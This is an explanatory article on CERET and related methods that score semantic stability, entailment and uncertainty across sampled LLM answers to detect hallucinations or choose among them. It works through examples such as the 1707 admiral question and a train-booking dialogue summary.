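# Refining language model outputs with semantic stability, entailment and uncertainty scores

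## Hallucination and the idea of comparing several answers

A large language model writes text in tokens, which are pieces often three or four characters long. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. No part of that procedure checks the result against the facts, so a model can produce fluent, specific prose that is entirely wrong. Researchers call this hallucination, a term that in its broad sense covers any fluent statement by a model that is false or that the source text given to the model does not support.

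Some remedies for hallucination compare several answers from the same model to the same question. These answers can differ, and their agreement is evidence about which to trust. A program can score how closely the answers agree in meaning, whether one follows from another or from a source document, and how uncertain the model seems. It can then use the scores to choose an answer, withhold it, cut parts of it or rewrite it. *CERET* (Cai, Su and colleagues, 2024), from Amazon's AWS AI Labs, presents a method that combines several such scores.

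### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a simple example of an error about the world. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Summaries can also depart from their source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary might contradict the article by stating that the FDA rejected the vaccine, or it might add a claim that the article neither supports nor refutes, such as that China had started testing a COVID-19 vaccine. A statement that departs from its source can still be true. In an example from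 *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the input text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model writes 1998, which is correct but contradicts the input. A fact-checker would need to compare the sentence with the input, rather than with an encyclopedia, to detect this fault.

Some researchers prefer a narrower definition. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, count only conflicts with the input or with the training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, although by 2024 the answer is false. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in their titles at five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the word for confident errors,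 so that "I don't know" never counts as a hallucination.

For methods that compare answers, it matters more whether the error changes from one attempt to the next. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. A model that has learned a common misconception instead gives the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error, and applies the label only when 15 further samples all match the original wrong answer in meaning.

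Many errors fall in between. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They apply it to a question that the model gets wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. They would call the sotorasib error, which another attempt can put right, a "semantic illusion". The older sense, from Farquhar and colleagues, is more useful for sampling methods because it picks out the errors that repeated sampling can expose.

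### Five answers to one question

The appendix to CERET gives a simple example of comparing several answers. Cai and colleagues asked a model which British admiral died in 1707, when four of his ships sank off the Scilly Isles. They had it produce five candidates, meaning five outputs for the same input. Three gave the correct answer, Sir Cloudesley Shovell. The other two were Russell and Viscount Nicholas Boyle.

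Candidates can differ because a program can draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability, instead of always taking the most likely one. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives Shovell a probability of 60% and the other two names 20% each. At temperature 1 these probabilities are unchanged, so five draws yield three Shovells on average. Shovell's share falls to 46% at temperature 2, but rises to 82% at temperature 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero.

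The next step is to compare the candidate answers. Exact string matching does not work, because it would treat "Admiral Shovell" and "Sir Cloudesley Shovell" as different answers though they name the same person. Two kinds of small auxiliary model help with this comparison.

- An embedding is a list of numbers standing for a text, such that texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. An embedding model should place the two versions of Shovell's name near each other and Boyle's further off. The distance is only a rough guide to agreement, since "Shovell died in 1707" and "Shovell survived 1707" share most of their words and their whole subject, and can lie close together too.
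- A natural language inference model, or NLI model, takes two texts in order and gives the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Entailment holds when a reader of the first text would take the second to be true. "Shovell drowned in 1707" entails "Shovell died in 1707". The reverse does not hold, because he might have died some other way.

A program can also examine the token probabilities themselves. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many continuations are about equally probable, and whichever one the model picks may well be false. However, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as uncertainty about fact. *Semantic Uncertainty*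 (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital". A model may divide probability between these two sentences even though they state the same fact. Some commercial services also hide token probabilities from their users. In the broad use of the terms, a black-box score needs only the output text, and a white-box score also needs the token probabilities. Manakul and colleagues instead call a score that needs token probabilities "grey-box" and reserve "white-box" for methods that read the model's full internal states.

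### Why agreement might signal truth

All these methods are based on the idea that a model's samples tend to repeat the same meaning, perhaps in different words, when it knows an answer, and to vary in meaning when it is guessing. Here, a model "knows" an answer if training has made that answer much more likely than the alternatives. For example, a person's birthday has one right date and, as Kalai and colleagues point out, 364 wrong ones, so a model without information about the person has little reason to settle on any of them.

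Agreement can therefore help even a model that is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a vote can recover the right answer from a model that is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are diverse. Suppose there are seven wrong answers, each with a 10% chance. With enough samples, the right answer is almost certain to get the most votes. With only five samples, and ties broken at random, it wins about 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample.

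Let *p* be the probability of the right meaning and *q* the probability of the most common wrong meaning. As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the right answer if *p* > *q* and on the wrong one if *q* > *p*. If the invented figures are changed so that a single wrong answer has a probability of 40%, higher than that of the right answer, more sampling only makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong one.

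The method assumes that wrong answers will differ from one another. Using agreement to decide whether to trust an answer at all also assumes that an answer is correct if the samples agree, which is false when the model repeats the same misconception every time. Tan and colleagues make this their central objection to the whole family of detectors.

Kuhn and colleagues tested this assumption by drawing ten answers per question from OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and counting the distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model had to answer from memory, the ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model answered correctly and 3.89 when it answered incorrectly, a strong difference in the predicted direction. On CoQA, where the model answers from a given passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77, a much smaller difference in the same direction.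 An average of 1.77 means that for at least 23% of the wrongly answered questions, all ten answers had the same meaning, so counting meanings gives no warning of those errors.

### From majority voting to CERET

The simplest way to compare several answers is to take a vote. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning on each problem 40 times, discarded the reasoning and kept the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. It needed no extra training or second model. But voting requires answers that a program can count as identical, such as numbers or multiple-choice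 letters. Wang and colleagues noted that the method could extend to open text with a good measure of whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023. They put two answers in the same group when an NLI model found that each entailed the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Semantic entropy measures the spread of probability over these groups, and it is high when the sampled answers disagree in meaning and low when they agree. At about the same time, Manakul and colleagues checked each sentence of a longer passage against 20 fresh samples of the whole passage, using only the output text.

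Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to a wide audience in *Nature* in 2024. They tested it on sentence-length answers and on short biographies, which they first split into separate factual claims. They also gave a version that only counts how many answers fall into each group, so it works on models whose token probabilities are hidden.

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, so it can show that the admiral question is risky but not which name to choose. CERET instead gives each candidate answer three scores. Semantic stability measures how closely a candidate agrees in meaning with the other candidates for the same input. Entailment measures how far the candidate entails the others. The third score, which the paper calls "inter-sample uncertainty", penalizes a candidate that lies close to answers given to other inputs, so cross-input uncertainty is a clearer name for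 it. CERET takes a weighted sum of the three scores and chooses the candidate with the highest total. To save computation, Cai and colleagues dropped the grouping step and measured distances between embeddings instead.

CERET selects one of five candidate answers and returns it exactly as the model wrote it, including any errors, although the word "refinement" in the paper's full title could suggest editing. If all five candidates are wrong, the output is wrong too, and CERET has no option to decline to answer.

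### How researchers grade the results

A method that flags doubtful answers needs a different test from one that picks between candidates. The usual measure for flagging is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. If two correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for semantic entropy over 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. A score with a high AUROC helps users decide which answers to doubt, but doesn't by itself improve the answers.

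On question answering, CERET's measure of answer selection is the hit rate, the share of questions for which the chosen answer exactly matches one on an accepted list. The list for the admiral question contains "Cloudesley Shovell" and "Sir Cloudesley Shovell". Russell scores zero, and so would "Admiral Shovell", even though it is correct. The hit rate is therefore a fair but slightly harsh proxy for factual accuracy on short answers.

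The oracle is the result if the best candidate were always chosen, so it is the upper limit for any method that only selects among candidates. The oracle result on the admiral question is correct because at least one of the five candidates is right. If all five had been Russell or Boyle, no scoring rule could have selected a correct answer.

Summaries have no short list of accepted answers, so Cai and colleagues graded them mainly with ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both summaries in the same order, even with gaps. Suppose the reference is "The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019". The summary "The FDA rejected the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" contradicts it but shares eight of its nine words,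 so it gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.89. "American regulators licensed an Ebola vaccine for the first time in 2019" is faithful but gets only 0.57. Cai and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares embeddings of the words, but it too measures similarity to a reference. They did not count hallucinations in either task.

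## Sampling candidates and scoring their semantic stability

The sampling settings limit how informative a comparison of candidates can be. A low enough temperature makes the candidates agree whether or not their answer is correct, and a high enough one can make them disagree even on a question the model usually answers correctly. Cai and colleagues drew five candidates per input at a temperature of 0.7, while Farquhar and colleagues drew ten at 1.0.

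### How many candidates, and at what temperature

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, varied the number of candidates and the temperature for Llama-3.1-8B on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. Their uncertainty score flagged wrong answers better with more candidates, although at low temperatures the gain levelled off at about ten. Temperatures of 0.5 and 2.0 both gave worse results than those in between. Cai and colleagues describe their temperature of 0.7 as high and chose it for variety, but it is towards the low end of the temperatures in this comparison.

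A small sample also misses some of the answers that a model could give. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, treat this as the ecologist's problem of estimating how many species live in a place from a small catch. If $n$ samples contain $m$ different meanings, and $f_1$ of those meanings turn up only once, one estimate of the true number is

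$$\frac{m\,n}{n-f_1}.$$

The five answers to the admiral question contain three names, two of which appear once, so the estimated total is 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5 names. The model probably has about two more names that it did not produce. This estimate is crude, and it is undefined when every sample differs, because the denominator is then zero. McCabe and colleagues calculate that even ten samples will probably miss at least one meaning whenever the model has more than four, if a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare. Ten is about the usual number of samples, according to *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples.

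For choosing an answer, this matters only if the missing meaning is the right one.

### Random sampling or beam search

Random sampling often produces duplicates when answers are short. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten samples for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. When answers were two to four tokens long, 30–50% of the samples duplicated an earlier one, compared with about 17% for answers of eight tokens or more.

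Beam search extends the most probable partial texts one token at a time, keeping only the top few at each step, so it ends with a list of distinct outputs. With random sampling, an answer can appear more than once, and how often it appears is an estimate of its probability. A list without duplicates loses that information. Suppose again that a model gives Shovell 60% and the other two names 20% each. Beam search returns each name once, and a plain average over the list would give Russell the same weight as Shovell. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore weight each output by the probability that the model assigns to it.

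They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which is based on how much the average quality of the remaining answers rises as a program discards the most doubtful ones. Discarding answers at random scores 0, and discarding them from worst to best scores 1. Averaged over six sets of questions, weighted beam search raised the PRR of a simple disagreement score from 0.505 to 0.543 with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 with Qwen 3 8B. On TriviaQA, three to five candidates gave most of the benefit. The advantage disappeared once answers were about seven tokens long. The method also needs token probabilities, so it doesn't suit services that hide them.

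CERET generates candidates using a form of beam search with temperature, and its stability score weights them all equally. With short answers, this could have lost the count of how many candidates gave each answer. The admiral example keeps that count because the model is prompted to give an answer followed by supporting reasons, so outputs with different reasons can still share an answer. Three of the five outputs named Shovell once the program had removed the reasons. It is unclear how closely such counts follow the model's real probabilities, because beam search favours likely texts and doesn't draw them in proportion to their probability.

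### Rewording the question

A program can also vary the wording of the prompt, because an answer might depend on incidental details of phrasing. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly would make such an answer look more stable than it is.

In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write three paraphrases of each question. They kept a paraphrase only if its embedding had a cosine similarity to the original of between 0.6 and 0.95, which removes near-copies and paraphrases that differ too much in meaning. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same.) They then sampled eight answers to each paraphrase at a temperature of 0.8 and grouped all 24 by meaning. Their grouping method was also new and combined exact matches, embeddings and an NLI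 model.

The tests measured the effects of paraphrasing and the new grouping separately and together. Averaged over six combinations of model and question set, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.705. Adding only the paraphrases lowered it to 0.696, adding only the new grouping raised it to 0.773, and adding both raised it to 0.789. The new grouping therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and paraphrasing alone made detection worse in three of the six cases. When added to the new grouping, paraphrasing clearly helped in only two cases, both with Qwen3-14B answering from memory, where it added about five points.

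Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, use the term "semantic stability" differently, to mean how often a model gives the same answer to ten paraphrases of a question when it always picks the most likely token. They count only this kind of instability as hallucination, so their definition excludes a wrong answer that never changes. One of their examples shows why this is too narrow for most purposes. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered paraphrases of "What is the largest planet?" with Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, and no answer appeared more than twice in ten. After they compressed the model, its stability on that question tripled because it gave the sun as its answer six times out of ten. Flouro and Chadwick, whose company develops the compression method, warn against optimising stability without also checking accuracy.

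### What the candidates cost

Cai and colleagues present CERET as a faster alternative to asking the model itself which candidate is best. They timed both methods on TodSum, a set of dialogues about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. CERET took 0.595 seconds per dialogue to score the candidates, including 0.411 seconds to run its two small auxiliary models. This was 9.4% of the 6.311 seconds that the large model took to rerank them.

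Both figures exclude the time needed to generate the candidates, according to a footnote in the paper. With Vicuna, one of the two 13-billion-parameter models tested, generation took 2.38 seconds. Including it brings the totals to about 3.0 seconds for CERET and 8.7 for reranking, so CERET takes about a third as long as reranking, rather than a tenth. CERET adds 25% to the time needed to generate five candidates. A comparison with generating a single answer would be more relevant to many users, but Cai and colleagues don't report that time.

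### The most central candidate

CERET's stability score starts by turning each of the $k$ candidates into an embedding $e_i$. The model for this is RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, and the embedding is its final internal vector at the marker that opens the text. The program averages the embeddings and measures how far each candidate lies from the average:

$$\bar e=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_j,\qquad s_i=-\|e_i-\bar e\|.$$

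Because of the minus sign, a higher score is better. Cai and colleagues allow either ordinary (Euclidean) distance or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity.

The average is usually not the embedding of any candidate, so it may seem odd to use it as a reference point. A short derivation shows why it works. Write the difference between two candidates as

$$e_i-e_j=(e_i-\bar e)-(e_j-\bar e),$$

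then square it and add up over all $j$. The cross term contains the sum of all deviations from the average, which is zero. What remains is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|e_i-e_j\|^2=k\,\|e_i-\bar e\|^2+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\|e_j-\bar e\|^2.$$

The last sum is the same for every candidate, so the candidate nearest the average also has the smallest total squared distance to all the others. The program finds it without comparing any pairs.

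For the admiral question, we can use invented embeddings in which the three Shovell answers are at (0, 0), the Russell answer is at (1, 0) and the Boyle answer is at (0, 1). Their average is (0.2, 0.2).

| Candidate | Copies | Distance to average | Total squared distance to the others | Share of the five answers that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shovell | 3 | 0.28 | 2 | 40% |
| Russell | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 80% |
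| Boyle | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 80% |

Shovell has the highest stability score, −0.28 compared with −0.82 for the others. The last sum in the derivation is 1.6 here, and the identity holds, since 5 × 0.08 + 1.6 = 2 for Shovell and 5 × 0.68 + 1.6 = 5 for the others. In the actual experiment, CERET's combined scores were 0.68 for Shovell, 0.45 for Russell and 0.39 for Boyle, and Cai and colleagues attribute the result mainly to stability.

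In another example from the paper, the model was asked to name the school run by Wackford Squeers in *Nicholas Nickleby*. Its candidates included "Dotheboys Hall", "Dotheboys" and "Squeers School". A plain vote would count the first two as different answers, but their embeddings are close, so each raises the other's stability. CERET chose "Dotheboys Hall", which is correct.

Squaring the distances has the drawback that one outlier can pull the average a long way. Suppose five candidates lie on a line, three at 0, one at 1 and one at 9. The average is 2, so the candidate at 1 wins, even though the three at 0 agree exactly. Adding up plain distances instead would favour the three at 0, which each total 10, compared with 11 for the candidate at 1. With plain distances, an answer shared by more than half of the candidates always wins.

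Fadeeva and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this choice. With random sampling, the average disagreement between an answer and each sample gave a better PRR than a squared distance to the average for five of their six models. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the PRR was 0.505 against 0.453. But they built their embeddings from an NLI model's judgments, and they were flagging doubtful answers rather than picking the best candidate.

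### Voting and stability as the same rule

Stability and majority voting are both cases of minimum Bayes risk selection, a method that researchers have mainly studied in machine translation. It treats the model's samples as a set of possible truths. For each candidate, the program works out the average loss if the truth were one of those samples, and it then picks the candidate with the lowest average. The choice of loss determines the rule:

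- If the loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 otherwise, a candidate's risk is the share of samples that differ from it, and the winner is the most common answer. This is majority voting.
- If the loss is the squared distance between embeddings, the winner is the candidate nearest the average, which is also CERET's most stable candidate.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, prove the result for exact match and a related one for cosine distance, where the best possible point is the average embedding rescaled to length one. That point may not match the embedding of any sampled text, so a system that has to return text returns a nearby candidate instead.

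They also prove that when a question has a single right answer, its average loss against the samples cannot be lower than the selected answer's. This is because the selected answer has the lowest average loss. In the admiral example, the lowest risk under exact match is 40%, since two of the five answers differ from Shovell. At least 40% of the answers are therefore wrong, whoever the admiral was. A low risk does not guarantee that the answers are right. If all five answers had been Russell, the risk would be zero and every answer would be wrong.

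Selecting the central answer made little difference in tests on question answering and translation. On TriviaQA, Tomov and colleagues took the most common of 20 answers from each of four models, the largest with 30 billion parameters. The error rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the rate from always choosing the most likely token. With Gemma 3 12B, for instance, it was 41.6% compared with 41.8%. In translation, picking a central sample scored about the same as ordinary beam search on a standard quality metric. Cai and colleagues report much larger gains for CERET on older models, though the two papers differ in their prompts and baselines.

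### Semantic entropy rates the question

Semantic entropy starts from the same samples but puts them into groups by meaning. If $p(C)$ is the probability of group $C$, the formula is

$$SE=-\sum_{C}p(C)\,\log p(C).$$

Discrete semantic entropy, the version that only counts answers, defines $p(C)$ as the share of samples in group $C$. The five admiral answers form groups of 3, 1 and 1, so the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Five answers with the same meaning would give 0, and five with different meanings would give ln 5, or 1.61.

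This calculation doesn't use the names themselves. If Russell had appeared three times and Shovell once, the entropy would still be 0.95, so it can rate the question but not the candidates. The two kinds of rating are easy to combine in principle, because the spread of the embeddings around their average also measures uncertainty about the question. Tomov and colleagues use it this way. CERET computes the same average but uses it only to rank candidates.

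Small samples bias discrete semantic entropy downwards, because it gives no weight to meanings that have not appeared. McCabe and colleagues compared estimates from ten samples with a white-box estimate from 100. Correcting the ten-sample estimates for unseen meanings reduced the error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it cut the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B from 1.79 to 0.69. The estimated number of meanings also worked very well on its own for flagging wrong answers, and only one other black-box method in the comparison ranked higher.

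### When every output is different

Grouping works well for names and dates but fails on longer outputs, where two candidates rarely mean exactly the same thing. Two summaries land in separate groups if only one mentions the phone number. Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of groups rose steeply with the length of the answer, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Once all ten samples are in groups of their own, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, for every question, and can no longer be used to distinguish safe outputs from doubtful ones.

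Their alternative, semantic nearest neighbor entropy or SNNE, drops the groups and uses the similarity $f_{ij}$ of every pair of answers. Each answer $i$ gets a closeness total $T_i$, which also counts its similarity to itself, and SNNE is minus the average logarithm of these totals:

$$T_i=e^{f_{i1}/\tau}+\dots+e^{f_{in}/\tau},\qquad SNNE=-\frac{\log T_1+\dots+\log T_n}{n}.$$

The total $T_i$ is large when answer $i$ has close neighbours, and the minus sign means that such answers get low uncertainty. The setting $\tau$ controls how much the nearest neighbours dominate the total, and changing it made little difference in the paper's tests.

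Five summaries can all fall into separate groups whether they differ only in small details or have little in common. If every pair has a similarity of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, discrete semantic entropy is 1.61 in both. With $\tau$ set to 1, SNNE is −2.45 in the first case and −2.03 in the second, so it ranks the second as more uncertain.

On five question-answering sets, SNNE had an average AUROC of 0.83 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. The improvement was larger on summarisation, where the PRR rose from 0.14 to 0.26 with ROUGE-L as the quality measure and from 0.37 to 0.64 with BERTScore. Both measures reward similarity to a reference summary, so these results don't show whether SNNE finds unsupported statements. The summaries were also short, either single sentences or email subject lines.

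Nguyen and colleagues measured the similarity of a pair of candidates with an NLI model, a leading embedding model and ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L, which simply measures word overlap, did best on summarisation. This result is partly circular when ROUGE-L is also the measure of quality, but it did best under BERTScore too, with a PRR of 0.64 against 0.56 for the embeddings. That is a poor result for embeddings, which are supposed to recognise shared meaning behind different words.

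Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, go the other way and replace the NLI model with embeddings. Their aim is to save computation. An NLI model has to run on each pair of answers, while an embedding model runs once per answer. They modify an earlier method, kernel language entropy, which works on a graph of the answers:

1. Embed each answer together with its question, so that a bare name or number has some context.
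2. Connect every pair of answers with a weight of exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the distance between their embeddings. The weight is 1 for identical answers and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
3. Let "heat" spread along the connections for a fixed short time, and record in a matrix how much passes between each pair.
4. Rescale the matrix so that its eigenvalues add up to one, and compute the entropy of those eigenvalues.

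When the answers agree, one eigenvalue dominates and the entropy is low. The admiral answers have an entropy of 1.55, using a weight of 1 between identical names and 0 between different ones. Five identical answers would give 1.35, and five different ones would give 1.61.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, EGKE had an average AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for kernel language entropy in the paper's tables. EGKE is thus about as accurate as semantic entropy and needs less computation. However, this result depends on the width σ. Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven values on all the models and question sets and kept the best, 0.1, which was also the smallest. At 0.2, the average drops to 0.77. A width of 0.1 is so narrow that two answers at a distance of 0.3 have a weight of only 0.01, which brings the method close to sorting answers into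 groups again. They tested EGKE only on short answers from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so whether it helps with long outputs is still unknown.

### Changed dates and missing negations

Texts with opposite meanings can have very similar embeddings. The appendix to *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) traces the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic. Under that definition, "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" count as similar because they have the same topic.

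Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, examined a working system that used embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction kept its original meaning. The system approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and had a similarity of 0.96. Altered quantities and units were harder to detect than negations. A sentence with a changed number nearly always had a higher similarity to the original than a faithful rewording did, because the faithful rewording changed more of the words.

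Embeddings do capture some differences in fact. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best embedding models distinguished them with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. The tests were small, with ten pairs in each condition, and did not include RoBERTa-base as CERET uses it. Still, they suggest that differences in wording obscure differences in fact.

The results for EGKE fit this explanation. It beat kernel language entropy in 24 of the 30 combinations. The six exceptions, one of them a tie, were all on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. The answers to these problems are numbers, and an embedding model may well place 14 and 41 close together.

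Stability scoring can select a candidate because its wording is typical, even if its facts are wrong. Suppose five summaries report when a drug was approved. Four give the right year in varied wording, and their invented embeddings are (−1, 0), (−0.5, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0). The fifth gives the wrong year in average wording, and the error moves its embedding only slightly, to (0, 0.1). The average of all five embeddings is (0, 0.02). The fifth summary is 0.08 from this average and the nearest of the others is 0.50 away, so stability scoring selects the only summary with the wrong year.

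## Scoring entailment between answers and against a source

An NLI model should be better than embeddings at catching a wrong year, because it is trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. But what it can detect depends on which two texts it receives and in which order. At least three different tests are called entailment scoring.

| Test | Question | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
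|---|---|---|---|
| Between candidates (CERET) | Does this candidate entail the other candidates? | An answer that few other candidates share | Errors that most candidates share, and false details added to an otherwise typical answer |
| Against a source | Does the source entail this candidate? | Statements that the source contradicts or doesn't support | Errors in the source itself |
| Claim by claim | Do the other samples entail each claim in this candidate? | False details that appear in only a few samples | Errors that most samples repeat |

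Only the test against a source needs a document and measures whether an output is consistent with it. The other two compare a model's outputs with one another, so they can work on trivia questions that a model answers from memory.

### Entailment between candidates

CERET's entailment score for candidate $y_i$ adds up how strongly it entails each of the other candidates:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathrm{ENT}(y_i,y_j)+LP(y_i),\qquad LP(y_i)=1-\bigl(1+q\cdot\mathrm{len}(y_i)\bigr)^{p}.$$

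ENT($y_i$, $y_j$) is the NLI model's probability that $y_i$ entails $y_j$. *LP* is a length penalty with two settings, $0 \le q < 1$ and $p > 1$. For the NLI model, Cai and colleagues used a version of DeBERTa, a small language model with 184 million parameters, trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Five candidates need 20 comparisons, because each of the 10 pairs is scored in both directions.

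For the admiral question, suppose the NLI model gives a probability of 0.95 between two copies of the same name and 0.05 between different names. Each Shovell answer is compared with two copies and two other names, so it scores (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 5 = 0.40. Russell and Boyle are each compared with four different names and score 4 × 0.05 / 5 = 0.04, so on short answers like these, the score ranks names by how often they appear, as a vote would.

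A real NLI model might not give such clear-cut probabilities, because CERET's formula compares the answers without the question. A bare name such as "Russell" is not a statement, so it cannot entail anything. Kuhn and colleagues avoided this problem by including the question with each answer.

### Extra detail raises the score

Answers that consist of the same name entail each other, but with longer answers entailment often holds in only one direction. Suppose we have three candidate sentences about Shovell, and the NLI model again gives 0.95 where entailment holds and 0.05 where it doesn't.

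| Candidate | How far it entails the others (CERET) | How far the others entail it |
|---|---|---|
| Shovell died in 1707 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Shovell drowned in 1707 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shovell drowned in March 1707 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

CERET would choose the third sentence, although its month is wrong (the ships sank in October) and no other candidate mentions one. A false detail doesn't lower a candidate's score as long as the candidate still entails the others. Scoring entailment in the opposite direction favours the vaguest sentence.

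Cai and colleagues expected the winning candidate to be rich in information, and they added the length penalty in case it became too long. With *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 2, for example, a 52-word summary would lose 0.107 and a 31-word one 0.063. In their experiments they set *q* to 0, which makes the penalty zero for every candidate, because their candidates generally had similar lengths. Even a nonzero penalty would have been imprecise, since it treats true and false details alike.

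The paper's example from TodSum shows how this can go wrong. A user asks for a train from Norwich to Cambridge, leaving after 12:15 on a Sunday. The agent finds one at 12:16 and offers to book it. The user replies, "I'm not sure if I need to book just yet", and asks how long the journey takes. The user then asks about All Saints Church, including its phone number and attraction type, and the agent gives the number and says the type is listed as architecture.

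Cai and colleagues print three of the five candidate summaries, with their combined CERET scores:

| Score | Words | Content | Comparison with the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 52 | The user wants help to book a ticket for 12:16 on Sunday. The agent gives the journey time, the cost and details of the church, with a phone number "for architecture enthusiasts". | The user had not decided to book. The number is the church's, and "architecture" is the type of attraction. |
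| 0.61 | 40 | The user asks about trains, journey time, seat prices and the church's location. The agent answers and offers to book. | The agent gave the price without being asked. The rest is broadly right. |
| 0.12 | 31 | The user gets information on train schedules, fares and nearby attractions. | No clear error, but few details. |

CERET therefore selected the summary with the most serious errors and gave the lowest score to the only one without a clear error. But the selected summary is the only one that includes the departure time and mentions the phone number. Cai and colleagues present it as a success because it mentions the phone number, and they report that it also had the highest entailment score. The 0.83 also includes stability and cross-input uncertainty, so entailment may not be the only cause. Even so, the longest summary came first and the shortest last, and their lengths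 are not very similar.

The reference summary also gives the wrong departure time, 12:15. A word-overlap measure would give a candidate a higher score for repeating this mistake.

### Checking a summary against its source

CERET could not have detected the booking error by entailment, because its NLI model compares the candidates only with each other and never with the dialogue. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had already tried using the source to choose between candidate summaries. For a document *D* and a summary *S* with *n* sentences $s_1$ to $s_n$, their score is

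$$\sigma(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D}N(d,s_j),$$

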